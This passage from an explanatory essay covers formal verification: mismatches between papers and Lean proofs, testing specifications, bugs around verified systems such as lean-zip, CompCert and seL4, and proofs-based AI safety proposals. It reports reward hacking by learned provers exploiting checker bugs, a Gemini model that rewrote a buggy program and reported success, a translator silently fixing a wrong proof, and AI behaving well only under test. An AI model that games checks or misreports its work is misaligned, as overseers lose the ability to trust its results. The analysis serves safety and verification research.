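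A theorem can also differ from what people say about it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish the Lean statement, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement described in the announcement. The Lean theorem behind the Connes result gives an infinite family of counterexamples, though one would have been enough. In the chapter on arithmetic circuits, reviewers accepted the theorem but wanted a narrower claim of originality, since the theorem's general methods already existed.

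The audit covers 18 reports on the ten results and finds no confirmed error in any main theorem. But Sienicki and Sienicki took part in the reviews, and the amount of checking varies between reports.

### When the printed proof and the Lean proof differ

An early review of OpenAI's theorem about quantum games mistook a text-extraction error for a reversed condition in a lemma. The lemma considers players who have won certain rounds, and its condition concerns their average chance of losing one of the others. The manuscript marks losing with a bar over a letter, but the software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewers read the condition as being about winning. Their counterexample applied only to that version. Sienicki and Sienicki, who worked on the review, report that the objection has been withdrawn, so the case is not evidence of a mismatch between the manuscript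 and Lean.

A later OpenAI proof shows that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, and described the Lean files as formalizations of the paper's results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found lemmas that don't match.

One lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of the derivatives of another function F. The paper uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5 and so proves a weaker bound. Both proofs split the function into waves and add up their contributions. The paper's version looks right, because with four extra derivatives the contributions shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof needs a fifth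 because it uses a cruder estimate. F has derivatives of every order, so the extra one probably doesn't affect the larger argument.

In another case, the Lean proof uses a different argument to get a different bound on the effect of pressure. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong. The Lean proof proves the main theorem using its own versions of the lemmas, so a mathematician who wants to cite the paper's version of a lemma still has to check the printed proof.

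An AI system translating a proof into Lean can repair a mistake without being asked. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original is 1. The model was supposed to translate this argument, but it produced a valid proof from the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean file compiled might conclude that the original proof was fine. *FaithformBench* (2026) therefore applies the idea of faithful translation to invalid reasoning too, so the translation of a wrong step should also be wrong, allowing Lean to expose it.

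Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop, which no computer can do. No program can therefore translate every possible text faithfully. But a person may still be able to check a particular statement, just as people can often tell whether a particular program will stop.

### How can a specification be tested?

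A specification is a formal statement of what a program or a theorem is supposed to achieve, and the easiest way to test one is to try it on examples. Someone who defines prime numbers can try to prove that 7 satisfies the definition and 9 does not. The second proof would fail if the definition let in every odd number. Trying `CorrectSort` on a function that always returns the empty list would reveal the missing requirement. An author can also show that hypotheses don't contradict each other by giving one case that satisfies all of them.

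*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes an automatic version of this test for problems with exactly one answer. If Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. The test flagged 1.8% of problems when GPT-5.6 Sol had written the statements. It can't detect a statement that has exactly one answer but formalizes the wrong problem, and checking ordinary examples also misses errors that affect only untried cases.

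Another approach is to prove consequences that should follow from the definition. A sorted list should be as long as the original, and trying to prove this from `CorrectSort` would fail, revealing the problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) automates this by testing what a formal statement implies and what implies it, without needing a correct version for comparison. Using the resulting scores to guide an AI translator led to 47% fewer outputs that had drifted from the original meaning. But a person or model has to choose the right consequences, and a wrong definition may still imply every one they test.

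Two people can also formalize the same claim separately and prove that their versions are equivalent. Anthropic's derivation of Mathlib's statement is such a check, though in one direction only. An independent version catches slips, but both authors may have misunderstood the claim in the same way, just as programmers who write separate checkers can make the same mistake. Proving the equivalence can also take work. ProofNet, for example, has had two formal definitions of a perfect set that mathematicians would use interchangeably on paper, but in Lean someone has to prove them equivalent first.

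When a paper already exists, a model can compare its statements with the Lean versions. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested one such tool, LeanTrail, on 98 definitions and results from three projects. LeanTrail uses the model only to check whether the statements match. A separate program checks whether the proof is complete, so that result doesn't depend on the model.

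One mismatch in their data involves the order of two phrases. The paper claims that a single constant works for every case, but the Lean version lets the constant depend on the case. Similarly, a program that always finishes within a fixed time limit differs from one whose limit depends on the input. Every program that eventually stops on every input has the second property, even if it takes a year on some of them.

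LeanTrail classified about 92% of the items correctly with either of the two models that Venturim and colleagues tried, but the models made different errors. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, 18% of the items that LeanTrail reported as fully formalized were not. LeanTrail made no such errors with GPT-6 Sol, but it recognized only about half of the fully formalized items. These rates are rough because only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized. Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm any report that an item is fully formalized before relying on it.

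Research on intent formalization tries to turn what a person wants from a program into a formal specification. A program often has no paper to compare it with, so researchers have to ask the person, for example by showing them an input and its output and asking whether they expected that output. The person can give useful answers without reading the specification, but may never have thought about the unusual cases where two specifications differ.

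*PaperFormalizer* (2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics. It shows each hypothesis of a Lean theorem next to the assumption in the paper that it formalizes, and marks any hypothesis that the paper left implicit. The author can then confirm or reject each hypothesis without reading the Lean proofs. Sometimes the author's intended claim is itself wrong. Of the 29 results in a paper on neural causal models, the system proved 20 and refuted two that could not be repaired without giving up the claim.

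## What does a proof about a program tell us about the program that runs?

A program can fail even if its proof is valid and its specification matches exactly what its author wanted. The proof is about a definition in a formal language, but the computer runs machine code that other software produced from that definition. Anyone who relies on the program therefore also relies on that software.

### From a definition to a running process

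Suppose a programmer writes a sorting function in Lean and proves that it sorts every list. Lean's kernel checks the proof, but it checks none of the steps needed to compile and run the function. Lean's compiler translates the function into C, and a C compiler turns the C into machine code. A linker joins this code to Lean's runtime, which does jobs such as allocating memory and reading files. The operating system then loads the program, and the processor executes its instructions.

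| Step | What people usually assume | What could replace the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The formal definition matches the program people will run | Compiling the definition itself, or a verified translation of existing code |
| Compiler | The machine code computes what the definition says | A verified compiler, or a proof about one particular output |
| Runtime library | Memory allocation and arithmetic work at every size | A verified runtime |
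| Operating system | It loads the program correctly and leaves its memory alone | A verified operating system kernel |
| Processor | It executes each instruction as its manual describes | A verified processor design, though a physical chip can still fail |

The first row matters most when the program already exists in another language. Someone who rewrites it in Lean by hand may prove theorems about a version that differs from the original. Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library SymCrypt with Aeneas, according to slides that Lean's developers presented in June 2026. Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean, which removes the risk of errors in rewriting by hand, but people then have to trust Aeneas to translate correctly.

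Nobody has verified Lean's compiler. Porto (2025) asked in *Question about verification of the C IR output* how developers check it. Henrik Böving, who works on Lean, replied that Lean is largely written in Lean. A compiler bug is therefore likely to show up when Lean compiles itself and runs its hundreds of tests. In the same thread, Niels Voss suggested verifying the compiler's C output rather than the compiler itself, because the exact meaning of Lean programs is probably very hard to describe.

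Some projects avoid Lean's compiler. SampCert, a verified library that adds random noise to data to protect people's privacy, has its own program for turning Lean definitions into code, so Amazon's customers who use SampCert depend on that program instead.

### The lean-zip case

Many programs compress data with a C library called zlib. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes an experiment from early 2026 in which Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had AI agents convert zlib to Lean. The agents wrote a readable version, lean-zip, which passed zlib's existing tests. They then stated and proved theorems about it, and started on a faster version that they would prove equivalent to the first.

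The main theorem is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. The AI had given the program a budget of steps, known as fuel, and the size limit was there only to ensure that the budget was large enough. A later version of the theorem lets the caller choose the limit.

Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so we need other evidence, such as the tests, that lean-zip compresses data in zlib's format. The theorem does not cover compressed data from anywhere else, such as a damaged download or a file that an attacker designed.

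Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, tested lean-zip over a weekend in April 2026. He describes the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on his blog, kirancodes.me. Before giving the code to Claude, he removed the theorems and documentation, because he thought the model might stop early if the files showed that the code was verified. He also removed an option to use the original C library, so that any bug in the remaining code would be lean-zip's own.

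Claude tested the program mainly by fuzzing, which means running it on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files by hand, based on known weaknesses in zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found four inputs that crashed the program, which revealed two bugs.

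One bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. An archive records the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded data size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program checks the figure first.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24 bytes, and it calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which go up to 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n had that maximum value, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then allocated only 23 bytes but let the program read up to n bytes into the array, so the data overwrote other memory. Attackers can sometimes use such a buffer overflow to take control of a program. According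 to the release notes for Lean 4.28.1 (14 April 2026), the same input now causes an out-of-memory error, and the developers added similar checks wherever the runtime allocates memory.

The proofs couldn't have caught the overflow, because Lean's logic allows arrays of any length and the faulty sum appears only in the runtime's C++ code. But both bugs depended on a size that the archive reader didn't check. A proof that the reader never requests more data than the file contains would have protected lean-zip from both, though other Lean programs would still have had the runtime bug.

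Gopinathan considers the clean result for the verified code more remarkable than the bugs. But it is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than it seems, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs. Claude wrote its own assessment without knowing about the proofs, and credited Lean's type system. The theorem's main benefit is that it guarantees decompression returns the right data, which tools that look for crashes and memory errors don't check.

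### Random tests of compilers

Researchers had seen errors around verified code before. CompCert, a C compiler written mostly in Rocq, comes with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the source program. The guarantee applies only if the source program does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each generated program has only one correct result and prints a checksum of its variables at the end. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority's, that compiler probably had a bug.

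Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert's unverified front end, the part that reads C programs, had six bugs that made the compiler generate wrong code. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but the code CompCert generated returned false. Two other bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce invalid instructions, but the assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected them.

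Yang and colleagues found many bugs in the middle stage of the other compilers, which optimizes the program, but none in CompCert's middle stage, which is verified. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. This is good evidence that the proofs worked, at least for the programs Csmith could generate, which didn't include floating-point numbers, recursion or strings.

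Majority voting worked well in these tests. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result, although Knight and Leveson had found that separately written programs often fail together. Yang and colleagues suggest that the compilers failed differently because each has its own internal representation of the program, and most compiler bugs are in the code that works on it. Lean's checkers probably vary less, since they all read the same exported expressions and apply the same rules.

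### What CompCert assumes

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, went through everything that could still make CompCert produce wrong code:

- Rocq's logic is consistent, and its kernel checked the proof properly.
- Rocq's extraction tool correctly translated CompCert into the language OCaml, and OCaml's compiler and runtime work.
- The formal definition of C agrees with the standard and with what programmers expect.
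- The unverified parts of the front end read the source text correctly.
- Unverified code correctly expands pseudo-instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", into real ones and prints the result as assembly code.
- The assembler and linker work.
- The models of the processor, and of the conventions that let code from different compilers work together, are accurate.

Several of these assumptions have failed in practice. CompCert once had an error in its rule for which of two variables a name refers to, so it reserved three bytes for an array that needed four. A variant called CompCert-KVX printed the instruction "and" where the verified part had produced "nand", which gives the opposite result. On four types of processor, the code for copying memory mishandled a case where two values used the same register (a small storage slot in the processor), so CompCert produced wrong programs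 without warning. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no bug in Rocq's extraction tool that has affected CompCert's output.

The processor models for three architectures had a subtler error. They did not specify that certain pseudo-instructions overwrite certain registers. This seems to have done no harm, because CompCert happened not to keep anything important in those registers. But a developer could have added an optimization that stored important values there, proved it correct using the faulty model, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code.

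### A study of three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, which may be lost, delayed or duplicated. The rules for keeping the computers in agreement, called protocols, are difficult to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, wrote test cases, and built a tool that duplicated or reordered messages and made file operations fail. They also checked each system for bugs found in the other two or in unverified systems.

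| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The shim layer, unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved state before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries installed, IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require servers to carry out each request only once |
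| Protocols | 0 | |

The researchers searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none, whereas mature unverified systems have many. Most of the errors they found were in interface code and specifications only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of what the proofs rely on. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its shim layer. However, the three systems were research prototypes, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere.

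One of the 11 shim bugs was in code that Rocq had generated from a verified definition. When a Verdi server fell behind, another server listed the entries it had missed, using a function that called itself once per entry. Each call used some of the memory reserved for unfinished calls, and after about 500,000 entries it ran out and the server crashed. The definition was correct for lists of any length, but its proof, like lean-zip's, didn't cover memory limits.

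Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer ignored duplicate requests. The changed program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and had not meant to guarantee that duplicates would be ignored. But someone who uses the library for bank transfers might assume that guarantee, and a later change to the code could then let the same transfer happen twice.

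### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 is the kernel of an operating system, the part that manages memory and keeps programs from interfering with each other. When Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, announced its verification in Isabelle, it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct.

On the processors seL4 supports best, its proofs no longer depend on the compiler being correct. After GCC has compiled seL4, an automatic tool proves that the machine code matches the C code. Checking each output instead of verifying the compiler is called translation validation. Gernot Heiser, who leads seL4's design, thinks this is safer than switching to CompCert, a verified compiler, because CompCert's proofs use a different logic and may define C differently from the seL4 proofs.

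The project publishes its remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, in the version for ARM processors, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel properly and put it into a valid initial state.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, including one that stores recent translations of memory addresses.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
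- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every way that information could get out.

seL4's developers know that the last assumption is false, because the model doesn't cover timing. The assumption about devices has practical consequences too. The code that controls an ordinary device can't break the kernel's security, but if the device can write directly to memory, someone has to verify that code as well.

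The proofs also rely on a list of conditions under which the kernel can safely access its own memory. The developers proved that the kernel meets those conditions, but Isabelle couldn't check whether the list was complete. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes ongoing work on some of these gaps, including a formal model of the cache for address translations.

seL4's developers advise people who doubt the proofs to worry about these assumptions rather than Isabelle. Publishing the assumptions lets a reviewer concentrate on a few small parts of the system. The tool that compares the C code with the machine code also uses automatic solvers, which the developers consider less reliable than Isabelle.

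### Replacing an assumption with a proof

Verified compilation removes the compiler from the list of things to trust. Four years before lean-zip, Carlsson and Rönning (2022), in *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL*, worked on a similar compressor in HOL4. They used CakeML's verified compiler, which Candle also relies on, so that their result would apply to the program people run. (Deflate is the compression method in zlib.)

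Engineers can also verify one more step of a compiler they already use. Framatome's TELEPERM XS is a control system that can shut down nuclear reactors. Engineers draw diagrams of what it should do, and software translates them into C. Another program, which shares no code with that software, checks that the C contains every block and connection in the diagram and runs the blocks in an allowed order. CompCert then compiles the C.

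The diagrams produce long runs of memory copies, which CompCert compiles inefficiently. The code that expands these copies is unverified, and Monniaux and Boulmé reported silent errors in it on four types of processor, so adding complicated optimizations to it would have been risky. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a verified replacement for this code in a variant of CompCert. An untrusted program proposes which copies to merge, and a verified checker accepts a proposal only if the result is equivalent to the original. This version can produce faster code, with less unverified code to trust.

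Another option is to prove theorems about the machine code itself. Appel and colleagues treated a program as a list of whole numbers, each encoding an instruction. They modeled how each instruction changes the registers and memory. For example, "add registers 2 and 3 and put the result in register 1" changes register 1 and leaves everything else as it was. A program is safe if it never reaches a state with no valid next step. They treated any instruction left out of the model as illegal, so an omission could make the checker reject a good program but not accept a dangerous one.

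This approach used to be very laborious, but zkSecurity describes an experiment in which AI agents write assembly code for RISC-V processors and prove it correct in Lean, with no compiler involved.

The processor's design can be verified too. *Granite* (2026) presents a RISC-V processor with a proof that connects its detailed design to a description of the instructions about 700 lines long, so people don't have to trust the design. If a proof about software uses the same description, they can combine the two proofs and don't have to trust the description either. They still have to trust a simplified model of the memory system and a program that prints the circuits in Verilog, a standard language for chip design.

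### Testing a model against the real thing

A proof can only connect one formal description to another, so at some point people have to compare a description with something that isn't formal. Lean's developers, for example, had to test the floating-point model in Lean 4.33.0 against the processor's own arithmetic, which compiled programs still use. The model lets Lean prove that 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3, which is true on real computers because they round these numbers in binary.

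The developers also corrected how Lean converts decimals into floating-point numbers, and the new version passes more than five million tests. But adding two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible pairs of inputs, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Tests work best when someone knows where errors are likely, such as where a result is almost halfway between two adjacent floating-point numbers. A mismatch would mean that a program gives a result that contradicts a theorem about it.

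Tests are also the only way to compare a formal definition with a standard written in English. Senjak (2018) wrote a specification of Deflate in Rocq and pointed out that nobody could prove the specification itself correct. He tested it on the Canterbury Corpus, a collection of files commonly used to compare compression programs.

Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing verified systems mainly where verified and unverified code meet. The tools they built for this can detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. One tool disables parts of a verified program and verifies it again. If the program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement, as IronFleet's specification was.

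### Side channels

A program can leak secrets even if all its results are correct. Suppose it checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. The check takes slightly longer each time another letter is right. Someone who can measure this needs at most 26 guesses for each letter, or 208 in total, instead of up to 209 billion. This timing is a side channel, a way for information to escape other than through the program's intended output.

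A safer program always compares all eight letters. But in Lean, functions that give the same output for every input are equal, so the two versions are the same function. Every theorem about one is also true of the other, so no theorem about them can show that only one leaks. To prove anything about timing, we need to represent the program as a list of instructions and add a model of what an observer can learn as it runs.

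De Moura gives the example of an AI system that rewrites a cryptographic library and adds a step that depends on a secret key. Tests of the output wouldn't reveal the problem, but a proof that the program's timing doesn't depend on the key would fail. That proof has to be about a low-level version of the program, because a compiler that preserves every result may still change the running time. Kraken, a project in the June 2026 slides, is a Lean model of the instructions for x64 processors, which most desktop computers use.

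The processor affects timing too, so *Granite*'s description of each instruction includes what an observer may learn when the processor executes it. The proof shows that the processor reveals nothing beyond this to an observer who sees only what the model allows. It does not cover attackers who can measure something the model leaves out, such as the chip's power consumption.

### Hardware faults

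A manufactured chip can have a defect that isn't in its design, and even a good chip can make an error. seL4's developers mention cosmic rays, which can change the contents of memory. The number 5 is 101 in binary, for example, and becomes 1 if the leftmost bit flips. A theorem about a program normally assumes that a value stays the same until an instruction changes it, so the theorem doesn't apply after such a flip. Tests don't help either, because the fault may never happen again.

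We can include faults in a model and prove that a system tolerates them. Suppose a program stores three copies of each number and uses the value that at least two of them share. We can easily prove that the value is right if at most one copy has changed. The assumption that no more than one copy changes is about physics, and engineers have to support it with measurements of how often memory fails.

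The proofs of IronFleet and Verdi account for some server faults, because their protocols keep copies on several servers and continue to work when a few crash. But the protocols assume that a faulty server stops, so they don't protect against one that keeps running with corrupted memory and sends wrong data to the others. Even for crashes, Verdi's proof covered only the protocol, and three of Verdi's bugs were in the unverified code that saves a server's data and restores it after a crash.

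## How much trust does a safety claim still need when a learned system wrote the proof?

Some AI safety researchers want developers to prove that a powerful AI system is safe before anyone lets it act. Learned provers would write the proofs, because people could never write enough. In principle, nobody has to trust the prover, since a checker rejects invalid proofs. But the safety claim also depends on accurate descriptions of the world and of the machine. And a prover trained with a reward for every accepted proof is much more likely than an honest author to find bugs in the checker that let invalid proofs through.

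### The proposal

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) set out a plan for controlling artificial general intelligence, which they expect to hack computers as well as the best people can. They think training a model to behave well is valuable but not enough, because people can find prompts that get around the training or alter a publicly available model. Under their plan, computers, drones and DNA synthesis machines would contain tamper-resistant hardware that would not run a program or carry out an action without a proof that it meets a formal specification. This extends proof-carrying code, which Appel and colleagues used for ordinary programs, to physical devices.

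In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, people would write the specifications with help from AI, and AI would write the programs and the proofs, "but not the proof-checker". They note that a checker can be tiny, such as one for the Metamath proof system that has 300 lines of Python. They don't expect these programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, a neural network would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would turn what it had learned into conventional code.

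They also argue that nothing short of proof is enough. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of some axioms has a proof from them. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of steps violates it, and a capable attacker may find that sequence. This seems right for an exact description of a finite machine. But the only proof might require checking more states than any computer could visit, so people may fail to find a proof even when the system is safe.

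*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader family of methods with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on a probability. The AI system can stay a black box if the verifier can show that its outputs are safe.

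Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because tests depend on conditions staying the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. An AI system might also recognize a test and behave well only during the test.

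Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million behind a programme to develop these methods. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple, and one of its aims was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its outputs first. That changed because AI advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely, Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026. The programme, which Ammann now directs, concentrates on open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs.

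ARIA moved £18 million to these tools from a cancelled plan to train specialized AI models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that general models will probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as supply chains and made cybersecurity the main application. In 2026 it invited proposals from teams that would build and verify security-critical components, and from teams that would attack them.

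### The premises of a safety claim

Suppose an AI system writes a program that controls the heater of a chemical tank, and the liquid must stay below 80 °C. A learned prover produces a proof that the program keeps it there, and a checker accepts the proof. To conclude that the real tank is safe, we need six premises:

1. The specification captures safety. Keeping the liquid below 80 °C is enough, and engineers haven't overlooked another danger, such as high pressure.
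2. The world model is accurate enough. It correctly limits how fast the heater can warm the liquid.
3. The formal statement expresses both the specification and the world model as the engineers intended.
4. The logic and any added axioms are sound.
5. The checker is right, so it accepted the proof because the proof is valid.
6. The deployed system is the one modelled. The tank runs the verified program, and its heater and thermometer work as described.

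If all six premises hold, the liquid stays below 80 °C and the tank is safe, so an accident would mean that at least one premise was false. The previous sections described ways that several of them can fail, such as misformalized theorems (premise 3), the kernel bugs that AI models found (premise 5), and the bug in lean-zip's runtime (premise 6).

The main attraction of the proposal is that the safety claim doesn't depend on the prover's honesty. Tegmark and Omohundro say that people can validate a proof whatever the goals of the AI that wrote it. But when AI does more of the work, people have to be more careful about the rest. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants software that helps people examine these by showing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

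### Adding up the chances of failure

The chance that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The sum counts cases where both happen twice, so it can be too high but not too low. The same applies to any number of events:

P(the safety claim is false) ≤ P(premise 1 fails) + … + P(premise 6 fails)

Unlike the multiplication for two checkers, this limit holds even if the failures are related.

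The figures in this table are invented. Premises 1 and 3 share one probability because both concern whether the statement requires what people want.

| What could be wrong | Chance |
|---|---|
| The world model | 5% |
| The specification or its formal statement | 2% |
| The match with the deployed system | 1% |
| The checker | 0.1% |
| The logic or axioms | 0.01% |
| Upper limit on the total | 8.11% |

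A perfect checker would lower the limit only to 8.01%. Halving the chance of an error in the world model would lower the limit by 2.5 percentage points, 25 times as much. If these figures were realistic, engineers choosing between verifying the checker and measuring how the tank heats up should do the measurements first.

The total is only an upper limit on the chance. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be slightly lower, at 7.93%. The chance of an accident could be much lower, because a wrong premise may do no harm. For example, if a world model overestimates how fast the tank heats up, the real tank is safer than the modelled one.

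The chance of a world-model error also depends on how long the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a proof that covers n steps, with a world model that has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. The system then meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 95% for 500 steps, which matches the 5% in the table. At one step a second, 500 steps take just over eight minutes. For 5,000 steps, the bound falls to about 61%.

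One response is to verify a system for a short period at a time and shut it down if nobody can verify it for the next period. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, describes a design that pairs an advanced controller with a more cautious backup. The verifier has to show only that the backup could still bring the system to safety, not that the advanced controller will always keep it safe, so it needs to look only a couple of steps ahead each time. This makes the proofs easier but doesn't remove the error in the world model, because the verifier uses that model to decide whether the backup could still recover.

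### What if the prover will use any proof that passes?

The 0.1% for the checker depends on who sends the proofs as well as on the checker itself. An honest author's mistake gets through only if it coincides with a bug. Developers train many learned provers by reinforcement learning, which rewards accepted proofs and makes the prover more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. A proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a valid one.

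Reward hacking is when an AI system earns its reward without doing the intended task. Dalrymple says in ARIA's 2025 interview that a trusted kernel makes this "much harder" than ordinary tests do, because a proof has to cover every case. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes how an early version of Google's Gemini model got around a test. Asked to write a test for a sorting program with a deliberate bug, the model rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported success. Comparator would catch the same trick in Lean if the faulty program were part of the trusted challenge file, because it checks that the definitions haven't changed.

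We can work out how much an accepted proof tells us from three quantities:

- q is the share of claims sent to the prover that are false.
- t is the chance that the prover finds a proof of a true claim.
- b is the chance that it gets a false claim accepted through a bug.

Of all the claims, a share qb is false and accepted, and a share (1 − q)t is true and accepted. The share of accepted claims that are false is therefore:

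qb / (qb + (1 − q)t)

Suppose half of 10,000 claims are false, t is 0.5 and b is 0.05. The prover finds proofs for 2,500 of the 5,000 true claims and gets 250 of the 5,000 false ones accepted, so about 9% of the accepted claims are false. If the claims are so hard that the prover can prove only one true claim in 1,000, it proves five true claims and still gets 250 false ones accepted, so 98% of the accepted claims are false.

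| | b = 0.000001 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier claims (t = 0.5) | 2 in a million | 9% |
| Hard claims (t = 0.001) | 0.1% | 98% |

The checker's code could be the same in all four cases. When half the claims are false, the formula simplifies to b / (b + t), so only the ratio of b to t matters. To keep false claims below 1% of those accepted, b must be at least about a hundred times smaller than t. For the hard claims, b can therefore be at most about one in 100,000.

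As with repeated attempts to fool two checkers, a longer search can increase b. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of succeeding, about 50,000 independent attempts are enough to bring b to 5%. More attempts also raise t, because they help the prover find valid proofs. But the prover usually finds a valid proof of a true and fairly easy claim early and stops, while a search for a proof of a false claim can succeed only through a bug.

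The 98% figure assumes, perhaps wrongly, that only false claims get through because of a bug. Someone who can prove `False` can use it to prove true statements as well. If the prover also exploited the bug on hard true claims, about half of the accepted claims would be true. That is about the same share as before checking, so acceptance would tell us almost nothing, and about 99% of the accepted proofs would be invalid.

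A b of 5% is also far worse than anything observed. Breitner hasn't seen AI agents try to exploit Lean bugs unprompted, so b may be tiny for most current uses. The false Collatz disproof shows only that b isn't zero. The calculation is a warning about provers trained hard on claims they can rarely prove.

It also suggests several ways to make accepted proofs more informative:

- People can test claims before sending them to the prover. If this reduced the false ones among the hard claims from 50% to 1%, the share of false claims among those accepted would fall from 98% to 34%.
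- A second checker that caught nine out of ten exploits would reduce it from 98% to 83%. With both measures, it would be about 5%.
- Engineers can raise t by making their systems easier to reason about. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* reports that Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, spent more than 24 hours on an almost hopeless proof because its user had set up the theorem in an awkward way.

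How closely people examine a proof should also depend on how hard the claim looked beforehand. If a prover suddenly succeeds after failing for weeks, its proof deserves more scrutiny than a routine one, even though the checker accepts both.

### A bet on a flawed proof

The LessWrong bet mentioned earlier is between two people who work on formal methods, Max and Thomas. In September 2026 they bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof would get past experts. Max wins if someone publishes a proof within a year that meets these conditions:

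- It passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time on it in Lean's discussion forum, for example because it claims to settle an important question.
- It takes people at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed.

The flaw can be a soundness bug or another weakness in Lean, or a subtle mistake in the statement, so Max could win even if the checker worked perfectly.

Max expects companies to train more models on formal proofs, because a program can grade the results, and thinks that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. This may already have happened. OpenAI's models found soundness bugs in Lean, and Max doesn't know whether they found all of them in a deliberate search or found some while trying to earn a reward. Max has also worked in computer security, where attacks have broken assumptions that people relied on. Rowhammer, for example,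 changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing nearby cells.

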